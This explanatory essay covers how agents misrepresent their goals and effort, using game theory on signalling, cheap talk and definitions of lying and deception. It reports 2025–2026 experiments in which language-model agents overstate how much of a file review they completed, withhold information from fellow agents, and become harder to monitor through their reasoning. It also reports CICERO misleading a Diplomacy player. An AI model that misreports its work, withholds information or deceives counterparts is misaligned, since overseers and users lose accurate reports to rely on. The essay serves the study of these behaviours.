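# Agents that misrepresent their goals and effort to one another

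## What agents can keep from one another

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. When agents work, bargain or compete with one another, each knows more about its own aims, skill and conduct than its counterpart does, and it can misrepresent them. Game theorists and economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, usually using employers and workers, insurers and customers, or rival firms as examples. Much of the recent evidence comes from experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, in which programs built on large language models share work, negotiate and compete.

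Suppose two reviewers, Mara and Theo, have to check a payment service before it goes live on Friday. They split forty files of code evenly. Theo would prefer to delay the launch by a month, because that would free staff for his own project, but he has told Mara that he wants to launch on Friday as much as she does. He opens eight of his files and reports that he has read all twenty. Some of his files deal with encryption, which he understands poorly, and he hasn't told Mara that either.

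Theo is hiding his goal, his effort and his ability, and Mara would need to respond differently to each if she found out. She could read the twelve skipped files herself. She could swap the encryption files for some of her own. If she learned that he wanted a delay, she would have to doubt everything else he had told her, including any faults he claimed to have found.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve AI models file-review jobs, including a go/no-go check on a payments service. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the gap. The researchers compared each report with the log of files the model had opened, so they did not have to decide why it had not finished the review.

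### Type and hidden action

An agent's goal and ability are part of what game theorists call its type, the private facts about it that shape its choices. John Harsanyi introduced types in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), where a player's type includes its payoffs, its resources, and what it knows or believes about everyone else. Effort is a hidden action, a choice that the counterpart cannot observe. Theo already has his type when he starts the job on Monday morning, but he chooses his effort file by file during the week.

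Kenneth Arrow made a similar distinction between hidden action and hidden information in *The Economics of Agency* (1984). His examples of hidden action include a doctor whose diligence the patient cannot judge and a manager whom shareholders cannot watch. He added the condition that the result must depend partly on luck. If it depended on effort alone, anyone who saw the result could work out the effort. Suppose each file in the payment service has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve files Theo skipped are sound is then 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78%, so the launch usually goes well and Mara doesn't learn that he skipped them.

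An agent can understate its ability as well as overstate it. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy that hides how much it could produce, because a planner who knew would set it a harder target.

It helps to distinguish an agent's type, such as a worker's ability, from its actions, such as the worker's effort. *Moral Hazard* (Eric Rasmusen, 2005) describes one version of the problem in which the employer knows the worker's ability but not the effort, and another in which only the worker knows the ability from the start. A bonus or an inspection can change how hard the worker tries but not the ability the worker already has, so when ability is hidden, the employer needs a way to find it out, such as a credential or a test.

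From outside, though, the two are hard to tell apart, because a thin report from Theo is equally consistent with laziness, incompetence and sabotage. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated two of these by experiment. They put ten copies of a model in a group, gave each copy tasks that needed information held by the others, and told all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. Passing on a piece of information had no downside for the sender. Groups of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, achieved only 17% of what perfect play would have.

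To find out whether the copies were unable to do the job or unwilling to help, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically and o3 only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks, it reached 95% of the ceiling. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. So o3 could do the work, and the loss came from information that the copies withheld or sent late. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern, reaching 91% when it only had to share and 80% when it only had to ask and submit. Mara can't run this kind of test, so she has to guess from one thin report whether an agent was unable or unwilling.

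### Common, mixed and opposed interests

How much Theo gains by misleading Mara depends on how far their interests agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places interactions on a spectrum from pure common interest, where anything that raises one agent's payoff raises the other's, to pure conflict, where one agent's gain always comes with a loss for the other. Interactions between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning that interests partly agree and partly clash. Mara and Theo's situation is mixed-motive because neither wants a payment service that loses customers' money, but they disagree about the date.

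Most situations seem to involve at least some common interest. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by working together. Real situations may not follow the same distribution as possible games, but the same researchers believe that pure conflict is fairly rare in life too.

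Agents can have mixed motives without being hostile to one another. In *EnactToM* (2026), Juneja, Lu and colleagues placed language-model agents in simulated households, where some tasks gave each agent private errands as well as a shared goal. The errands did not contradict the shared goal, but turns and messages were limited, so an agent busy with its own errand could delay the joint plan. Its partners had to work out whether it was doing so.

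Agents have little to gain from misrepresentation when their interests are fully common or fully opposed. In the first case, an agent that misleads its partner about anything relevant to the task hurts itself, and in the second, the counterpart has no reason to believe what it says. When interests partly agree, a false statement can benefit the agent that makes it, because true statements are common enough to be worth listening to. This is awkward for Mara because Theo's goal is part of his type, so she does not know at the start how far their interests agree.

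### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Mara is playing what game theorists call a game of incomplete information, in which some player does not know another's payoffs or options. Harsanyi distinguished this from not having seen another player's earlier moves, which corresponds to hidden action. Games of incomplete information had seemed intractable because of an endless regress, in which Mara's choice depends on what she thinks Theo wants, Theo's depends on what he thinks she thinks he wants, and so on.

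Harsanyi dealt with this by imagining that chance picks each player's type from a population before play begins. Every player knows the mix of types but sees only its own type. Theo's type then becomes one more unseen move, made by chance, and ordinary game theory can handle unseen moves. This assumes that both players have the same mix in mind. Two strangers may well not, and Harsanyi went on to treat cases where they don't.

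In this framework, a belief is the probability one agent assigns to each of the other's possible types. Suppose every reviewer is either an ally, who shares Mara's goal, or a rival, who does not. Before Theo says anything, Mara thinks there is a 0.6 probability that he is an ally. This starting belief is her prior. Then he says, "I share your goal." His statement is a signal, meaning any message or visible act from which a counterpart draws conclusions. How much should it change her belief?

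Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take the probability that Theo is an ally and makes the statement, and divide it by the total probability that anyone in his position makes it:

belief after the statement = (0.6 × how often allies say it) ÷ (0.6 × how often allies say it + 0.4 × how often rivals say it)

If allies and rivals both always make the statement, the probability that a reviewer who makes it is an ally is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6, so Mara has learned nothing. If allies always make it and rivals make it half the time, the probability is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. In a group of sixty allies and forty rivals, for example, all sixty allies and twenty of the rivals would make the statement, so sixty of the eighty who make it would be allies.

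| How often rivals say "I share your goal" | Reviewers out of 100 who say it | Belief after the statement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 0.6 | The rule gives no answer, since nobody is silent |
| Half the time | 80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Never | 60 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, all types send the same signal, and game theorists say that the types pool. In the bottom row the types separate, meaning that each sends a different signal, so Mara can tell Theo's type from what he says. The middle row is partly revealing. Because the words are identical in all three rows, Mara learns from the difference between how often allies and rivals would say them, not from their content. To use the rule, she therefore needs some idea of what rivals do.

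### Equilibrium

Bayes' rule takes the rivals' behaviour as given. Working out which behaviour could last requires payoffs. Suppose that trusting Theo's half of the review saves Mara one day if he is an ally and loses her two days to repairs if he is a rival, while rechecking his files neither gains nor loses her any time. If she puts the probability that he is an ally at 0.6, trusting him is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 days on average, so she rechecks. At 0.75, trusting him is worth +0.25 days, so she trusts him. At two thirds, the two choices are equally good. Assume also that Theo wants her trust whether he is an ally or a rival.

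An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In a game with signals, the receiver's beliefs must also follow from the senders' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, as Joel Sobel explains in his survey *Signaling Games* (2007). The middle row of the table is not an equilibrium. If the statement wins Mara's trust and silence does not, a rival who stays silent half the time would do better by always making the statement. The bottom row fails for the same reason. Once every rival makes the statement, as allies do, Mara's belief falls back to 0.6 and she rechecks everything.

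The top row passes, provided that Mara would also recheck the files of someone who kept silent. Theo then cannot do better by changing what he says, and Mara cannot do better by trusting him. Honest reviewers, who are 60% of the population, fare poorly because their work is rechecked anyway. This happens because the statement is cheap talk, meaning that it carries no penalty, binds no one and cannot be verified by Mara. The belief of 0.75 could survive only if making the statement carried a greater penalty for a rival than for an ally.

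Equilibrium is a benchmark that often leaves many outcomes possible. Sobel shows that a standard signalling game, even one with costly signals, typically has many pooling equilibria and many separating ones, so the theory makes few clear predictions without further assumptions. Equilibrium also requires the players to know a good deal. Mara has to know the mix of types and the habits of rivals, and Theo has to know how she will respond. Experiments are needed to find out whether people or programs come close to this.

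### Language-model agents

Many recent experiments use language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses messages and actions over many steps. As *MCAIR* (2026) describes a step, the model receives a context, which typically holds its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and uses it to produce reasoning and an action. The action might be a message to another agent or a command that opens a file. Its result goes into the context for the next step.

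For such an agent, effort such as checking a claim or inspecting a plan uses text, time and computing power, as Malenfant (2026) notes in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, and the benefit often goes to another agent. So a program can face a temptation like Theo's, whether or not it has anything resembling laziness.

Unlike a human subject's reasoning, an agent's reasoning is text, which the experimenter often sees and the other players usually do not. Yadav and colleagues read 8,807 private thoughts from 45 runs of their game and found that agents in the weaker groups had often withheld information deliberately, with no sign that they had misunderstood the task. In the experimental markets of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), each agent wrote private comments for its future self to use and public ones for its competitors. The private comments averaged 83.5 words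 and the public ones 40. This gap shows that agents held something back, but not that they lied, since a private plan can be long for innocent reasons.

An agent's written reasoning is evidence about its motives, but it can mislead. Yadav and colleagues concede that a model may write reasoning that rationalises its choice rather than leading to it, though the patterns in their data were consistent across runs. Researchers also can't always see the full reasoning. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) draws on the full reasoning of GLM 5.3, an open model, but only on company-provided summaries for the closed models.

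Agents' private reasoning may also be getting harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decrease in how well outsiders can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. Findings that rest on private reasoning are therefore most reliable for the models whose reasoning the researchers read. Researchers can compare an agent's report with the log of its actions, as Smyth and colleagues did, without access to its reasoning.

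## Lying, deceiving and withholding

Comparing a report with a log shows whether the report is false, but not whether the agent lied or deceived anyone. Theo, who opened eight of his twenty files, could tell Mara, "I have read all twenty," which is false. He could say truthfully, "I found no serious faults in my half," and let her assume that he looked at all of it. He could also hand in his work without comment. Mara may end up with the same mistaken belief in all three cases. James Mahon notes in *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there is no universally accepted definition of lying. The dictionary definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, combines a condition on what is said with a condition on the speaker's purpose.

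### Sobel's definitions

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) models a sender who knows the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision. He defines lying by the content of the message, deception by its effect on the receiver's beliefs, and damage by its effect on the receiver's payoff.

A message has an accepted meaning if both sides understand it to mean that the true state is in some set of possibilities. The message is a lie if the true state is outside that set and true if it is inside. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. For a student who scored 31 in an exam, "I scored 40" is a lie, "I scored over 25" is true, and "I scored 31" is the whole truth. A message with no accepted meaning, such as a large bet at poker, is neither true nor a lie.

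Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel supports leaving it out by citing an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. Each feature made people more inclined to call the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief had the largest effect.

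Deception requires a model of how the receiver interprets messages. A message *m* is deceptive in a given state if the sender could have sent another message *n*, after which the receiver would have given the true state some positive probability, and

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that rules out the true state)

for some *p* of at least 0 and less than 1. In other words, *m* leaves the receiver with the beliefs that *n* would have produced, diluted with beliefs that are certainly wrong. If there are only two possible states, this just means that the receiver gives the truth a lower probability after *m* than after *n*. The comparison is with what another message would have achieved, and the receiver's belief before the message plays no part in it.

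A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a decision with a higher payoff for the receiver in the true state.

Mara's case shows that a lie may not deceive and that a deceptive statement may do no damage. If all allies but only half of the rivals say "I share your goal", she gives "rival" a probability of 0.25 after the statement and 1 after silence. A rival who makes the statement therefore lies and deceives her. He also damages her, because she trusts him and loses two days to repairs. If every reviewer makes the statement and Mara would learn nothing from silence either, the rival still lies, but he deceives no one because her probability for "rival" stays at 0.4 whatever he does. If every reviewer makes the statement but she would take silence as a confession, the rival's statement does deceive her, because it leaves "rival" at 0.4 when silence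 would have raised it to 1. It still does no damage, because she rechecks his files in both cases.

A lie can also leave the receiver fully informed. Suppose professors call every fair student good, every good student excellent, and every excellent student the best in years. An admissions officer who knows this can move each student down one step and judge them correctly, even though every letter is false. Sobel uses the term "puffery" for exaggeration that the receiver fully corrects for.

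People who know how often others lie can still be deceived. Sobel discusses a model by Kristof Madarász in which a sender gains from a good report but pays a larger penalty if the receiver audits it and finds it false. Suppose half of a supplier's parts are sound, and the supplier reports all of these and half of the faulty ones as sound. A buyer who hears "sound" correctly puts the probability that the part is sound at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. She audits when auditing is cheap enough, which in equilibrium happens just often enough that the supplier gains nothing on average by lying. If a false report earns 1 and the penalty is 2, she audits half the time. Her beliefs are right on average. But when the supplier reports a faulty part as sound, she thinks there is only a one-third chance that it is faulty, while an honest report would have made her certain. By Sobel's definition,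 the supplier deceives her each time this happens.

### Inferring belief and intention from behaviour

Sobel's formula does not mention the sender's purpose. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, put purpose at the centre. They start from a philosophical account on which deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game, with variables for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows for what affects what and what each agent observes. It lets a researcher change one variable and work out how the agents would respond. In such a game, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

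1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

The main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only it knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

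To test for intention, the researcher asks what the signaller would do if it already had the result it wanted. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would gain 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. Since it actually defends, it must be doing so to prevent the attack. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives the general rule that an agent intends an outcome if it would not mind acting differently with that outcome guaranteed.

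The test for belief is similar. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would if it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. The target believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. This belief is false when the signaller is weak. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it defends in either case, so its behaviour does not depend on whether the proposition is true.

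The tests give some odd results. A strong signaller that always defends does not count as believing it is strong, because the test detects only beliefs that affect behaviour. The target counts as believing the signaller is strong even though it knows there is a 10% chance that the signaller is weak. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a graded measure of belief might be more precise, and that an agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify its beliefs and intentions.

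Under the intention condition, accidentally causing a false belief is not deception. In another of their examples, a submarine truthfully sends the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and gives a second submarine a false belief. The sender intended to influence the second submarine's course, but not to cause the decision that the false belief produced.

The definition is explicit enough that Sahbane and colleagues could write a program to check its three conditions in every possible setting of two small games. They used the program during training to reject deceptive strategies. In the war game, a learner trained without this check adopted the deceptive strategy, while one trained with it learned the best honest strategy. The researchers warn that checking every setting may be impossible in larger problems.

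Researchers can rerun a scenario with a language-model agent, guarantee the outcome, and see whether the agent still misleads. They can also get evidence on the third condition by comparing the agent's private plans with its public messages. The agent's counterpart in a single conversation usually can't rerun the scenario or see those plans.

### Definitions without intention

Whether programs have beliefs and intentions is disputed, and some definitions of deception don't depend on the answer. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to deceive a target about a fact when the agent's best strategy changes what the target does, the agent would have no such influence if the target could observe the fact, and the target acts differently from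 how it would act after observing the fact.

The definition of deception is broad. In one example, an AI is rewarded only for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault. It reports the diamond's position in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand, so the operator has to guess. The definition counts the AI as deceptive even though it gains nothing from the confusion. The definition also covers an AI that keeps an intelligence report from a commander without having read it. The researchers call this generality "both a strength and a weakness". Passing such a broad test gives strong assurance, but failing it does not show whether the system was trying to create the false belief or merely explained itself badly.

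Other researchers define deception by its benefit to the signaller instead of by intention. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls a signal deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that does not match the signaller's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action actually or potentially benefits the signaller. The idea comes from the study of animals. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that a firefly that lures prey with a false mating signal probably has no intentions about its victim's beliefs. But if the signal brings it food, natural selection will preserve the signal, so the misleading is not accidental. Reward in training could similarly preserve misleading signals in an AI system.

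Benefit can be hard to identify, though. Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content because it lacks ability and gains nothing from the user's response. But if training rewarded answers that users accepted, an invented reference could earn reward just as a deliberate falsehood could. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the model believed the reference was real, so this definition avoids intention but still depends on the signaller's beliefs. Martínez also argues in *Deception as cooperation* that benefit-based theories, in particular that of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

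For AI systems, the choice of definition depends on how the finding will be used. An overseer who wants to protect users from false beliefs, whatever their cause, has reason to prefer a behavioural definition. Such a definition also closes a loophole that Ward and colleagues describe, in which a system meets a standard of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs. Intention matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. If the diamond report misled the operator unintentionally, rewriting it in plain words would solve the problem, but an agent that wanted the operator to be wrong would have a reason to look for another way to mislead them.

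### Misleading truths, silence, promises and errors

The table applies Sobel's definitions and the intention-based definition to five awkward cases. When the sender has incomplete information, it uses that information as the standard, as Sobel suggests.

| Case | A lie? (Sobel) | Deceptive? (Sobel) | Deceptive? (Ward and colleagues, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker player bets heavily on a weak hand and the opponent folds | No | Yes | Yes |
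| A speaker misleads a listener with a true statement | No | Yes, if a franker message was available | Yes, if the speaker did it to influence a decision |
| An agent says nothing and a mistaken belief persists | No | Yes, if speaking would have corrected it | Yes, if the agent kept quiet to influence a decision |
| An agent breaks a promise that it made sincerely | No | No | No |
| A speaker passes on an error that it believes | No | No | No |

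Paltering is misleading someone without saying anything literally false. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, give the example of a furniture maker whose friend admires the desk in his office. He bought it in a shop, but he says "thank you" and lets the friend think he built it. Theo's remark about finding no serious faults misleads in the same way. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a palter can do as much harm as a lie, and sometimes more, because it is harder to detect and the speaker can claim that the listener misunderstood. They also suspect that palters do more harm than lies in total, though they concede that counting them would be difficult. A rule that forbids only false statements would still allow an agent to palter.

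The definitions disagree more sharply about silence. By Sobel's standard, silence is deceptive whenever the sender could have brought the receiver closer to the truth by speaking. That makes much ordinary privacy deceptive, including a buyer's silence about the most she would pay. Many philosophers distinguish deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this distinction as disputed. The intention-based definition requires a false belief. Theo's silence about how many files he read does not deceive Mara if she has no idea of the number, but it does if she is about to approve the launch because she mistakenly thinks he read them all, and he keeps quiet so that she will approve it.

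A promise concerns the future, which the speaker does not yet know, so an agent can break a promise without having lied. If Theo promises Mara on Monday that he will read every file, and means it, her belief about his plans is accurate. When he gives up on Wednesday, he breaks the promise, but that doesn't make it a lie. If he then doesn't tell her that he has given up, his silence raises the problem described in the previous paragraph. To tell a broken promise from a false one, an observer needs evidence of what the agent planned when it made the promise.

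Ward and colleagues illustrate honest error with a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate. When the umpire wrongly calls a ball in, the player comes to believe something false, but the umpire believes it too, so the third condition fails. Their 2022 definition lacks this condition. Taken literally, it implies that even this umpire has an incentive to deceive, because the player sometimes acts differently from a player who saw where the ball landed.

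### False signals that everyone expects

Poker suggests that a signal can deceive even when everyone knows it is often false. Suppose that half of a player's hands are strong, and that she bets heavily on all of those and on a third of her weak ones. An opponent who knows this and sees her bet heavily puts the probability of a strong hand at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.167), or 0.75. If her hand is in fact weak, the bet has moved him away from the truth by lowering the probability he gives to a weak hand from 0.5 to 0.25, even though he may well be right to fold.

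The firefly case is harder. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives probabilities for a simplified version. An area contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash is certain it has found a mate. When a few predators begin to copy the flash, fireflies mistake them for mates and are killed. Once every predator flashes and the prey have adapted, a flash indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then raises the prey's estimate of the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth.

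Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash is no longer deceptive. They compare it to a game in which a ball lies under one of three cups. A player who lifts one cup and finds it empty raises her probability for each of the others from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so its probability should have fallen, but she has learned something true and has not been misled. A flash likewise rules out the possibility that the area is empty and leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged. They call the predator sneaky but say it only withholds its identity. This argument does not cover the poker bet, because players bet more often on strong hands than on weak ones. Fallis and Lewis accept that a player can deceive an opponent who knows what the player is doing.

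Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose model of costly lying Sobel discusses, treat a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the strategies in use. Equilibrium beliefs never conflict with these, so by this definition no one can be deceived in equilibrium. Sobel replies that a receiver who knows a sender's habits perfectly can still be wrong on a particular occasion, as the buyer of faulty parts is, because the sender has information that the receiver lacks.

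Under his own definition, whether the firefly's mating flash is deceptive depends on what other signals the predator could send and how prey would read them, even if no predator sends them. If the predator can only give the mating flash or stay dark, and prey take darkness to mean an empty area, then no available signal would reveal the predator, and the mating flash is not deceptive. If the predator could also give a different flash that prey would recognise as a predator's, the mating flash is deceptive.

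Readers of the essay also objected that the verdict can change with how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose that 51% of people are evil and the rest are good. Evil liars make up 2% of the population, and everyone else tells the truth. When a stranger says that he is good, the probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, so if he is one, the listener has moved towards the truth. But the probability that he is evil at all has fallen from 51% to about 4%, and that is what matters to someone choosing a friend. One objection to this example is that strategic evil people would all lie, which would remove the effect. The reply was that some people may be willing to do harm but not to lie.

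In another reader's example, an object lies to the north, south, east or west with equal probability. Two thirds of witnesses point towards it, and one third point the opposite way. Suppose the object is in the north and a hostile witness points south. The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but her probability for south rises to 2/3, so she walks away from the object. Whether her beliefs became less accurate depends on the measure. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true answer, so her score improves. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors on all four answers, and her error grows from 0.75 to about 0.89. Fallis and Lewis leave open which measure is right. The witness deceives her by Sobel's definition, because pointing north would have raised her probability for north to 2/3.

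One can also drop the assumption that a signal means only what a listener can infer from it. According to the essay, Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Fireflies and their mates both gain if the flash means "mate here", so on this view that is its meaning, and a predator that flashes sends a false message no matter how many prey expect it. This requires enough honest use to establish the meaning. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis, 2021) later gave a different account of meaning, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

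Whatever we call false signals, expecting them does not make them harmless. A firefly that knows about predators that imitate mating flashes must still either approach a flash, with a one-in-three chance of being eaten, or give up real mates.

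## Stated intentions when interests agree, differ or clash

When Theo tells Mara "I share your goal", she learns nothing, because allies and rivals both gain by saying it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out how informative it can be.

### How much cheap talk can convey

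Suppose the payment service needs a delay of between 0 and 30 days, with every length equally likely, and only Theo knows how long. Mara will set the delay, and she wants it exactly as long as the service needs. Theo wants it slightly longer, and Mara knows by how much. On a scale where 0 is no delay and 1 is 30 days, let *t* be the delay the service needs and *a* the delay Mara sets. Her payoff is −(*a* − *t*)², and Theo's is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. If *b* is 0.05, he wants a day and a half more than the service needs.

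Theo can't credibly tell Mara the exact number. If she took his figures at face value, he would add a day and a half to each. If she subtracted a day and a half, he would add three. But he can credibly tell her which of several ranges the number falls in, as long as he never prefers to name a different range.

Call the boundaries of these ranges *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ = 1. When Mara hears a range, her best choice is its midpoint. If the true number lies exactly on the boundary *t*ᵢ, Theo's ideal delay is *t*ᵢ + *b*, and he must be indifferent between naming the range below and the range above. So his ideal must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

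*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each range is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width *w* and there are *N* ranges, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With *b* = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so Theo can send at most three distinguishable messages. The lowest range has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, and the cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15. In days, Theo can tell Mara that the service needs 0 to 4, 4 to 14, or 14 to 30, and she sets a delay of 2, 9 or 22. If the service needs exactly 4 days, he wants 5.5, which is as far from 2 as from 9. The ranges widen towards the top because Theo is biased towards long delays. When he says that a short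 delay is enough, this goes against his bias, so Mara can rely on a more precise statement.

None of these messages has to be a lie in Sobel's sense. "Between 4 and 14 days" is true but imprecise. Mara's typical error (the root mean square) falls from 8.7 days with no message to 3.8 with these messages. Averaged over all possible delays, both would do better if Theo could commit in advance to reporting exact numbers, but once he knew the number, he would want to report a slightly different one.

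Theo can send two messages that tell Mara different things only if 4*b* is less than 1, so his messages tell her nothing once *b* reaches 1/4, which is 7.5 days here. Suppose the service needs no delay, the case in which Theo should be most willing to admit that a short delay will do. He wants 7.5 days. If he admits the truth, Mara sets 0, and if he says what he would say for any other true number, she sets 15, the average. Both are 7.5 days from his ideal. With any larger true number, he strictly prefers to exaggerate, so he sends the same message whatever the truth is, and Mara ignores it.

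The formula gives an upper limit. For any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which Theo talks at random and Mara doesn't listen. It exists even when *b* is zero, so identical interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it.

### Lying about what one will do

Theo's message in this model concerns a fact, whereas a stated intention concerns something the speaker has yet to choose. The listener therefore has to ask whether the speaker would still want to do it if she believed him. Two friends who want to meet would still want to go where they said they would, but an attacker who names his target would want to go elsewhere if the defender believed him. So in a game of pure conflict between fully rational players, the defender ignores the announcement, and the attacker gains nothing by lying.

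Armies nevertheless put great effort into such lies. Before landing in Normandy in 1944, the Allies pretended they would attack at Calais. Crawford explained this case in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) by dropping the assumption that everyone is fully rational. In his model, some senders always tell the truth or always lie, and some receivers always believe a message or always assume the opposite. The remaining players are sophisticated and know how common each kind is.

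In a simplified version, every defender is either credulous or sophisticated. The attacker announces that he will land at Calais, and he wins if he lands where the defender isn't. Suppose 70% of defenders are credulous and go to Calais. The attacker lands in Normandy and beats them. The sophisticated 30% foresee this, go to Normandy and stop him, so he wins 70% of the time.

Suppose that only 30% are credulous. If the attacker always landed in Normandy, he would win only 30% of the time, so he does better to pick a beach at random, with equal chances. The sophisticated defenders go to Normandy with probability 5/7, which leaves each beach defended half the time overall. The attacker wins half his battles whatever he announces, and credulous defenders do as well as anyone else. In Crawford's fuller model, sophisticated players in some cases exploit the others without being fooled themselves,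 and in other cases their play protects everyone.

Whether a false announcement benefits the person who makes it depends on how many people believe such announcements. People make them more or less often depending on how much they dislike doing so.

### What people do

Uri Gneezy measured both in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). One student knew how two options would divide some money and told a second student, truthfully or not, which option would earn the second student more. The second student then chose an option without ever learning the amounts. Seventy-five pairs played each version. Gneezy also asked other students to choose between the same divisions themselves, so they could take the larger share without lying.

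| Gain to the sender from lying | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied | Chose the same division when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

About 78% of receivers followed the message, and most senders expected them to, so a sender who cared only about money would have lied every time. Fewer senders lied when the lie did more harm for the same gain, and in every version fewer people lied for the money than took it when they could do so openly. The senders therefore seem to have disliked lying itself as well as the harm it did.

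Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested promises in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or rely on player B. If A relied on B, B could take $14 and leave A nothing, or roll a die and take $10. The roll gave A $12 with probability 5/6 and otherwise nothing, so an A who got nothing could not be sure whether B had rolled. When B could send A a written message beforehand, the share of A players who relied on B rose from 56% to 74%, and the share of B players who rolled rose from 44% to 67%. The messages were cheap talk, so they should have changed nothing if the players cared only about money.

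Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was that B feels guilty about falling short of what B thinks A expects. Christoph Vanberg questioned this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) by giving some players a new partner after messages were exchanged. Players tended to keep their own promises but felt much less bound by what somebody else had promised their new partner, even though that partner had the same reason to expect the promise to be kept.

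### CICERO

In 2022, Meta ran an early test of whether a program could use such promises. Its program CICERO played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then write down their moves at the same time, with nothing to enforce their agreements. In forty online games against 82 people, CICERO scored more than double the average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. It planned moves for itself and its partner, then wrote messages to match the plan. Meta described it as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

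Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was reassured, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack.

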